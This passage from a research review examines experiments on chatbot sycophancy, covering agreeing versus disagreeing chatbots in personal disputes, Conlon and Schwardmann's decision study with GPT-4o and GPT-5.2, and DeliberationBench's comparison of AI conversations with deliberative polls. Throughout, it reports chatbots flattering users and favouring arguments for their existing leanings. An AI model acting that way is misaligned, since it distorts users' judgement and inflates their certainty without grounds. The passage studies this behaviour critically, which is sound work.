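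Cheng and colleagues published a larger version in *Science* in March 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* describes two experiments with written disputes and one with a live chat, which again compared a flattering chatbot with one that pushed back.

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) summarises the result by saying that users became more convinced they were right. The 2025 paper's design can't show this, because participants rated their behaviour only after the conversation and no group talked to a neutral chatbot or to none. The published percentages imply that the average rating in the live chat was about 5.2 with the agreeing version and 4.2 with the disagreeing one. That difference could come entirely from criticism, if people would have rated themselves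 at 5.2 without any advice, or entirely from agreement, if they would have said 4.2. In Rathje and colleagues' study, which had a control group, agreement raised the extremity of political views about as much as disagreement lowered it, which suggests that both contribute, at least in politics.

"Convinced" is also doubtful because Cheng and colleagues asked people how right or wrong the behaviour was, which measures their position, but not how sure they were of their answer. A person who moves from 4 to 5 has decided that they were somewhat in the right, but may be just as unsure about it. Of the two sets of experiments, only the political ones provide evidence on the distinction between extremity and certainty.

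Many of the people in the live chat probably started out unsure. The researchers wanted opinions that could still change, so they looked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes disputes, such as leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business. They turned away the 881 of 1,713 volunteers who had no experience very similar to one of their four examples. But without an initial rating, the data can't show whether the most uncertain people's opinions changed most. Cheng and colleagues checked many traits, including personality and attitudes to AI, but not how sure people were beforehand. None of the traits they checked significantly changed the effect, which they take as a sign that anyone can be susceptible.

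The effect may have been smaller in the live chat because people knew more about the quarrels they were discussing. Someone who lived through a quarrel remembers things the chatbot was never told, while someone imagining a stranger's quarrel has only a paragraph to go on, much like the newcomer and the transport researcher. The experiments also differed in other ways. Reddit users had found the writer at fault in all the written disputes, so there were good arguments for disagreeing with the writer.

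Nobody established who was at fault in the real disputes. Some participants may have been right, in which case the agreeing chatbot led them to a better answer. But it was less likely than the disagreeing one to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This omission is a form of framing, and it would make the advice poor even when the verdict was correct. Participants didn't seem to notice, since they called the agreeing chatbot fair or objective about as often as the disagreeing one. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again.

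### When no answer is right

Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) gave 482 adults personal dilemmas with no right answer, so an AI could support or oppose a choice without being right or wrong. Agreement from the AI raised people's confidence in their choices. Disagreement did not significantly lower their confidence, but it made them think less of the AI.

If disagreement really has no effect on people's confidence, the way they learn from advice is hard to justify. Suppose someone is 60% sure that taking a new job is the choice they would endorse after long reflection, and they believe an adviser picks the better option 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement should raise their confidence to 78%, and disagreement should lower it to 39%. They should expect the adviser to agree 54% of the time, so the weighted average of the two results is 60%, the same as their starting confidence. The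 average equals the starting confidence for any adviser. A person whose confidence rises after agreement but doesn't change after disagreement will therefore become surer on average just by asking, even if the adviser answers at random.

However, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a fall in certainty, and other experiments found one. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeing chatbots lowered certainty. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from panels of three or five AIs on questions about income, reoffending and dating. In one set of results, confidence rose by 0.40 to 0.51 points when the panel was unanimous and fell by 0.21 to 0.23 when it was divided.

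These panels suggest why disagreement from a single chatbot might have little effect on people's confidence. People can decide that a single adviser who disagrees with them is a bad one, which fits the lower opinion of the AI in the dilemma experiment, but they are more likely to take disagreement among several advisers as a sign that the question is difficult. The panels aren't a direct test of agreement with the user, though, since a unanimous panel may contradict the person and a divided one contains at least one AI on each side. The type of question may also matter. A chatbot can give gun control supporters facts they didn't know, but it has no better information than they do about whether they would miss their home town.

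### Agreement without flattery

In most of these experiments, the agreeing chatbots could be warm as well as supportive. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied warmth and support separately in conversations about driverless cars with 224 US adults. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Half then argued only for that opinion, while the other half kept presenting both sides. Within each half, some praised the participant and some stayed neutral in tone. Participants rated driverless cars before and after the conversation on four seven-point scales, such as foolish to wise.

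Attitudes did not change significantly overall, but this test couldn't have detected the effect of agreement because it averaged changes towards and away from driverless cars. Sun and Wang chose the topic because opinion was evenly split, with 45% in favour and 40% against in a preliminary survey. If an agreeing chatbot had made every supporter half a point more positive and every opponent half a point more negative, the average would have moved by only 0.025 points.

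Their exploratory analysis is more useful. Among people who started on one side, they counted those whose attitude stayed the same or became stronger.

| Chatbot | Attitude held or strengthened |
|---|---|
| Agreeing, neutral tone | 72.9% |
| Agreeing, with praise | 67.9% |
| Balanced, with praise | 60.4% |
| Balanced, neutral tone | 57.1% |

Agreement seems to have helped people keep their views, and praise added nothing to that effect. But the gap of about 12 percentage points between the agreeing and balanced chatbots could be due to chance in a sample this small. The count also includes people whose views didn't change at all, and Sun and Wang report a slightly larger average change with the balanced chatbots. So agreement may have kept some people from softening their views without strengthening anyone's. That would resemble the number task, where agreeable examples mostly kept confidence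 from falling.

People who started at 1 or 7, the ends of the scale, changed the least. This is partly because an agreeing chatbot couldn't have moved their ratings any further out. Sun and Wang also point out that driverless cars are less political than many subjects, and that agreement might reinforce opinions more on divisive ones.

Flattery affected how authentic the chatbot seemed. When it praised people, they found it less authentic if it also agreed with them (3.55 out of 7) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). Without praise, they found it more authentic if it agreed (4.09) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. One man whose chatbot had agreed with him in a neutral tone was sure it hadn't been programmed to agree, and thought he had made good points. Plain agreement may therefore be harder to recognise as sycophancy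 than agreement with compliments.

The test of flattery was weak, however. Participants rated the praising versions of the chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for being encouraging, warm and complimentary, and the neutral versions 4.81. Because participants hardly noticed the difference, the experiment can't rule out that stronger flattery would affect attitudes.

### Why argue with a machine?

When a chatbot disagrees with people, they like it less and suspect it of bias, but they may still resist it less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes work in which Tomaino and Jung had people discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought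 they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

Tomaino traces this to what people believe about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only ones fixed by its programming. They raised fewer objections because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and people who don't voice objections may not think of them. The chatbots' concessions in Jiang and colleagues' debates show that this belief about AI is often mistaken.

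These findings are compatible with the experiments on agreement because the studies made different comparisons. Rathje and colleagues compared an AI that agreed with an AI that disagreed, whereas Tomaino and Jung compared an opponent labelled as an AI with the same opponent labelled as a human. People can dislike a disagreeing chatbot, resist it less than they would a person, and still end up closer to its view. Rathje and colleagues' participants became less extreme and less certain after talking with the disagreeing chatbot, even though they thought it was biased.

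Differences in attitude strength could explain why a challenge from an AI seems to meet little resistance in one case but leaves confidence nearly intact in another, as in the personal dilemmas. Few people care much about when they exercise, so they lose nothing by giving up the argument. A person with a firm view on abortion has objections ready and a reason to voice them, whether or not the opponent can be persuaded. If this explanation is right, the reluctance to argue with an AI matters most for people who are undecided.

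This explanation is untested. The experiments differ in subject, instructions and measures, and Tomaino describes the effect's direction but not its size, so nobody can tell whether it is larger than the effects on political opinions.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* tested the same kind of labels on beliefs that are probably firmer. Participants rated their confidence in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before and after debating it with a chatbot, which some of them believed was a human. According to the rest of the title, the beliefs fell "not because of but despite being perceived as AI", so the AI label seems to have hurt persuasion there instead of helping. Weak attitudes would produce that pattern, but people who believe health conspiracies may also distrust AI for the same reasons they distrust doctors and drug companies.

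A direct test would keep the subject the same. Researchers could ask people how sure they are of their views on morning exercise, have a random half write down their reasons, and a few days later have everyone debate the same model under either label. If weak attitudes explain the results, the AI label should make less difference to the people who wrote down their reasons. Counting the objections in each conversation would show whether those people also argued back more.

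## Advice from ordinary assistants across many decisions

Most people who ask an assistant for advice haven't told it to agree with them, and Conlon and Schwardmann studied this more ordinary case in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,510 US participants each made 10 decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. Some decisions had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on tastes or values, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, or how much the government should spend to spare 100 people a month-long illness.

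Participants first said which of two directions they leaned in, such as giving "a substantial amount" or "little or nothing". In about a third of cases, the control condition, they then decided without any chat. In the rest, they first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The researchers told the ordinary version of the chatbot little more than to have a short, friendly conversation about the decision. A more sycophantic version had the added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. A ready-made opening message stated the participant's leaning, and participants sent it unedited 86% of the time.

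### Measuring whether advice drives people apart

Divergence means the difference between the average choices of people who lean in opposite directions. Suppose that, without a chat, people who lean towards giving a lot give the stranger $1.80 on average, and people who lean towards giving little give $0.80. The divergence is $1.00. If the averages after a chat are $1.70 and $0.90, the divergence is $0.80, so the chat has brought the two groups 20 cents closer.

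Other tasks use hours, percentages or gallons, so Conlon and Schwardmann divided the choices in each task by their standard deviation in the control condition. If that standard deviation is $1.00 for the gift, the change in the example is −0.20 standard deviations. A negative number means convergence and a positive one divergence.

The control condition includes people with the same stated leanings, so ordinary fluctuation in their answers can't explain a difference. But the measure doesn't capture a default lean in the chatbot's advice that affects everyone equally. If the chatbot persuaded both groups to give 30 cents more, the gap between them would stay at $1.00.

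To measure how sycophantic the chatbots were, the researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the choices and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark which ones each chatbot raised. Claude agreed with human research assistants 79% of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other.

The paper reports that the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the participant's leaning. The regression behind this figure implies about half that, because the figure adds together the differences for arguments on each side. The chatbot raised about 40% of the listed arguments that supported a participant's leaning and about 26% of those that opposed it, a gap of 14 points. It was still sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised in an average conversation supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic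 version.

### Sycophantic advice, but closer choices

The table shows how each chatbot changed people's answers compared with the control condition, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of people leaning towards the higher option | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Choices of people leaning towards the lower option | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
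| Gap in how sure they were of which side was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Errors in tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a right answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Without a chat, the opposite-leaning groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap. One participant was leaning towards putting little money into a fund shared with two strangers. The chatbot said it was tempting to hold back, then suggested contributing 40% to 50% as a middle course. The participant put in $1.61 out of $3.

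The estimate of 0.22 is probably too high, because three of the 30 tasks offered only two options. Someone who has already decided to vote, for example, can't choose voting more strongly, so in these tasks a chat can do little to widen the gap but a lot to narrow it. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices for these three tasks, the convergence fell to 0.14, which is still clearly different from zero.

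Convergence was also widespread, with the gap narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks, though not always significantly. The clearest divergence was in the price people would pay for coffee, but it just missed significance, and one such result among 30 tasks could easily be chance. Convergence was smaller and not statistically significant in tasks with a moral element, but the difference from other tasks could also be chance.

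Few experts predicted this result. The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected that a sycophantic chatbot would make people's choices diverge. The researchers asked about sycophancy just before asking for this forecast, which may have encouraged the specialists to predict harm. But the forecast was reasonable, and it is consistent with the rule task, in which agreeable examples kept people attached to wrong guesses.

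Extra sycophancy did push in the direction the experts expected. It removed nearly all of the convergence, but it didn't drive people's choices further apart than they were without a chat. However, after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, the two groups became surer that the right answer lay on their own side, and the gap between them on this measure grew by 0.12. Anyone who looked only at the choices would have concluded that the more sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect on people.

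The ordinary chatbot also made people more certain, and in the seven tasks with a right answer they had some reason to be, since their errors got smaller. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the rise in certainty remained after the researchers accounted for differences between people and tasks, but the fall in errors was no longer significant. In the other 23 tasks, where nobody can check whether the added certainty was justified, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty significantly more than the ordinary one did.

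Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable. In the experiments where people preferred a chatbot told to agree with them, the alternative was a chatbot told to disagree, whereas the less sycophantic chatbot in this study already took their side most of the time.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the main chat products in September 2026. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, but all of them raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. There was no clear trend since 2024. This comparison covers only the models' first replies, which no participants read.

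### Do people discount sycophancy?

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people take information from the chatbot and discount the sycophancy they have learned to expect. A simple model shows how this could work. The assistant has an honest estimate of the best answer, and it shifts this estimate towards each user's leaning by a certain amount, the slant. Users subtract the slant they expect, then move part of the way from their own view to what remains. As in Gerber and Green's formula, that part is larger for users who are less sure of their own view. The change in the gap between two users who lean in opposite directions is:

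change in gap = weight × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Suppose two people would choose 70 and 30 on a 100-point scale, the assistant's honest estimate is 55, and both people give its advice a weight of 0.2. If the assistant slants its advice 10 points toward each person's choice, it recommends 65 to the first and 45 to the second.

| Situation | Leaning high | Leaning low | Gap |
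|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Slant of 10, users expect 10 | 67 | 35 | 32 |
| Slant of 10, users expect none | 69 | 33 | 36 |
| Slant of 30, users expect 10 | 71 | 31 | 40 |

In the second row, both users correct the advice to 55 and move towards that figure. In the last row, the assistant is much more sycophantic than they expect, and the gap stays at 40, which resembles the result for the more sycophantic chatbot.

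However, convergence doesn't prove that users discounted the advice. The users in the third row take it at face value and still end up closer together, because the two recommendations (65 and 45) are closer together than the users were. In this model, the gap between completely trusting users shrinks as long as the slant is less than half the initial gap.

As further evidence, the researchers report that people who used AI at least weekly converged more (by 0.29, against 0.07 for people who used it less). They suggest that infrequent users underestimate how sycophantic AI is. But if that were the only difference between the groups, the formula implies that infrequent users should also have ended up further apart with the more sycophantic chatbot, by about the same margin. They did not, as the changes there were −0.04 for frequent users and −0.01 for infrequent ones. Infrequent users hardly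 responded to either chatbot, so they seem more likely to have given AI advice less weight than to have missed its sycophancy. They also rated the conversations as less useful.

There is better evidence that people used the information. Their errors were smaller, and their choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. In tasks with a right answer, choices also converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. The share of supporting arguments predicted convergence better than flattery did. Research on chatbots told to agree similarly found that one-sided facts affect opinions more than praise.

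The researchers also tested several other explanations for the convergence:

- **Backlash.** People might notice the flattery and move the other way. But then more sycophancy should have produced more convergence, and it produced less.
- **Time to think.** Choices didn't converge more in longer chats. This is a weak test, because almost all of the chats lasted about three minutes.
- **Fresh objections.** Opposing arguments might count for more because people hadn't thought of them. In fact they had about as much influence as supporting ones, or slightly less.
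- **Sweetened criticism.** Agreement might make people more willing to listen to objections, but objections had no more effect when the chatbot also gave more support.
- **Noise.** A confusing chat could scatter people's choices and so pull the averages towards the middle of the scale. It should also have increased errors, which instead fell.

Most of these tests compare conversations that differed for reasons the researchers didn't control, so they are only suggestive. If supporting and opposing arguments count equally, and the chatbot gives more supporting ones, people who simply added them up should have moved apart. Discounting for expected flattery would explain why they didn't. So might the chatbot's tendency to propose compromises, such as the 40% to 50% it suggested to the person considering the shared fund, because a compromise draws people from both sides toward the middle whether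 or not they expect flattery.

### What a forced leaning hides

Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure how strongly participants leaned before their final choice. Participants had to pick one of the two directions, with no scale or "undecided" option, and were asked about their certainty only afterward. The experiment therefore can't show whether advice affects people with weak leanings differently.

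Undecided participants can't converge. Suppose some have no idea how much to give the stranger and pick a leaning at random. Without a chat, those who picked "a substantial amount" will give about as much on average as those who picked "little or nothing", so there is no gap to close. But the opening message gives the chatbot their leaning, and the chatbot supplies arguments for that side.

In the model, suppose two people would both choose 50 but have picked opposite leanings, and the assistant slants its advice by 10 toward each person's leaning. If they expect the slant, both move to 51. If they take the advice at face value, one moves to 53 and the other to 49, so they now disagree because the assistant was sycophantic about an arbitrary click.

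The average could hide such an effect. If the ordinary chatbot moved the undecided half of participants 0.10 standard deviations apart and the other half 0.54 closer together, the average would be a convergence of 0.22. The published results don't establish whether this happened. The researchers could have checked with one extra question about how strong each leaning was.

The decisions were also mostly private and had little to do with identity. The closest to politics was a question about a hypothetical law that would raise incomes by $5,000 and prices by 10%. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may confirm people's views more strongly on subjects tied to their identity, and cite the experiments in which chatbots agreed with users about politics and personal conflicts.

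### When is a shift an improvement?

Convergence is not good in itself. When a task has a right answer, accuracy is the standard, and the ordinary chatbot met it. But people who hate losing money should put less into shares than people who don't mind, so an assistant that moves both groups towards the middle may leave each with a worse choice. The same problem arises with opinions on policy.

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out that a model rewarded for leaving users' opinions unchanged might stop people from changing their minds even when they want to. They propose instead comparing an AI's effect on opinions with that of a deliberative poll. Hewitt and colleagues designed DeliberationBench to make this comparison, in a study where people discussed policy proposals with one of six models.

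The benchmark came from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Of the 65 proposals, 29 concerned energy, taxes, benefits and voting, and 36 concerned how chatbots should behave. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support among people who had discussed the topic with an AI to the average change in the original poll. They told the models to hide which model they were but gave them no instructions about the topic, so the shifts reflect the models' default behaviour.

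The two sets of changes tended to rise and fall together. An association this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time for the US policy proposals and 1% of the time for the chatbot ones. The association also held within political parties and, for the chatbot proposals, within groups of people who had started with similar attitudes.

These percentages indicate that the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, but they don't measure how close it is. An AI can also slant every proposal by the same amount without weakening the association. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, while an AI changes it by 0, +1 and +2. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, even though the AI's change is one point higher for every proposal. This could matter for the US policy questions, since liberals tend to favour most of the 29 proposals, such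 as a wealth tax and faster growth of solar power. A model with a liberal default lean would raise support for nearly all of them.

The distance between Democrats and Republicans, however, shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but they did not test this. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was sycophantic and still brought people with opposing leanings closer together, so sycophancy alone does not necessarily prevent convergence.

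### For and against deliberation as a standard

The standard's main attraction is that people who disagree about free buses can both accept it, as long as they think balanced information and discussion with opponents are a fair way to change one's mind. They don't have to agree on which way an assistant should move opinion. Participants in a deliberative poll also hear objections they might never have looked for, and if they change their minds, they mostly do so because they find the reasons convincing.

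Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Any choice of what goes into the "balanced" material involves some bias. The ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An AI might inform people better than the poll did, in which case a difference between the two would count in the AI's favour.

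Kroner Dale and colleagues add that the standard assumes another random sample of citizens would have shifted in roughly the same way. An AI could also move people in the right direction with bad arguments or incomplete information. They therefore don't want companies to train models to match the polls. They treat a missing or negative association as a warning sign, and recommend separate tests of whether a model leaves people with accurate beliefs and represents different views fairly.

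Newer research on deliberation makes the difference in partisan distance harder to interpret. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two large online polls, including the international version of the poll that supplied the 36 chatbot proposals. Both polls had control groups that answered the questions twice without briefing or discussion, and opinions in these groups consistently became less spread out. Among people who deliberated, opinions became less spread out on some questions and more spread out on others. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation, of which roughly half found more polarisation and half found less.

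A narrower range of opinion is therefore weak evidence that people have deliberated, since asking them again can also narrow it. For the same reason, if AI conversations don't narrow the range, that is only weak evidence against them. The shrinking distance between parties is a different measure, but the figure of 0.31 compares opinions before and after the polls, so asking again may account for some of it.

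Goyal and colleagues propose checking whether people change order. Suppose three people rate their support for free buses at 20, 50 and 80. If each moves halfway to the centre, they end at 35, 50 and 65, in the same order as before. If they instead end at 50, 65 and 35, the spread of opinion is the same as in the first case, but the strongest supporter has become the most doubtful. Kendall's rank correlation distinguishes the two cases by subtracting the share of pairs of people who swapped order from the share who kept it. It is 1 in the first case and −1/3 in the second, where one pair kept its order and two swapped.

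This correlation was lower among people who deliberated than in the control group on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Deliberation changed who agreed with whom, even where the overall spread stayed almost the same. Hewitt and colleagues compared averages and spread, so their results don't show whether AI conversations do the same. A change in who agrees with whom doesn't prove good reasoning, though, because an adviser who persuaded people of random conclusions would also cause one.

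In a third event, 617 people deliberated in 116 small groups. Opinions shifted towards whichever side group members spoke up for, and shifted more when speakers gave reasons or examples. Statements that added new information were not linked to larger shifts in the same way. People who had said nothing on the topic shifted almost as much as those who had spoken. The researchers did not assign what anyone said, so the pattern may have other causes. It is encouraging that reasons seemed to matter, but the result also suggests that people's considered opinions depend partly on who else is in their group.

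The standard also leaves out people who form their first opinion during the discussion. The polls let participants answer "no opinion", but Goyal and colleagues' measures need a number from both before and after the discussion.
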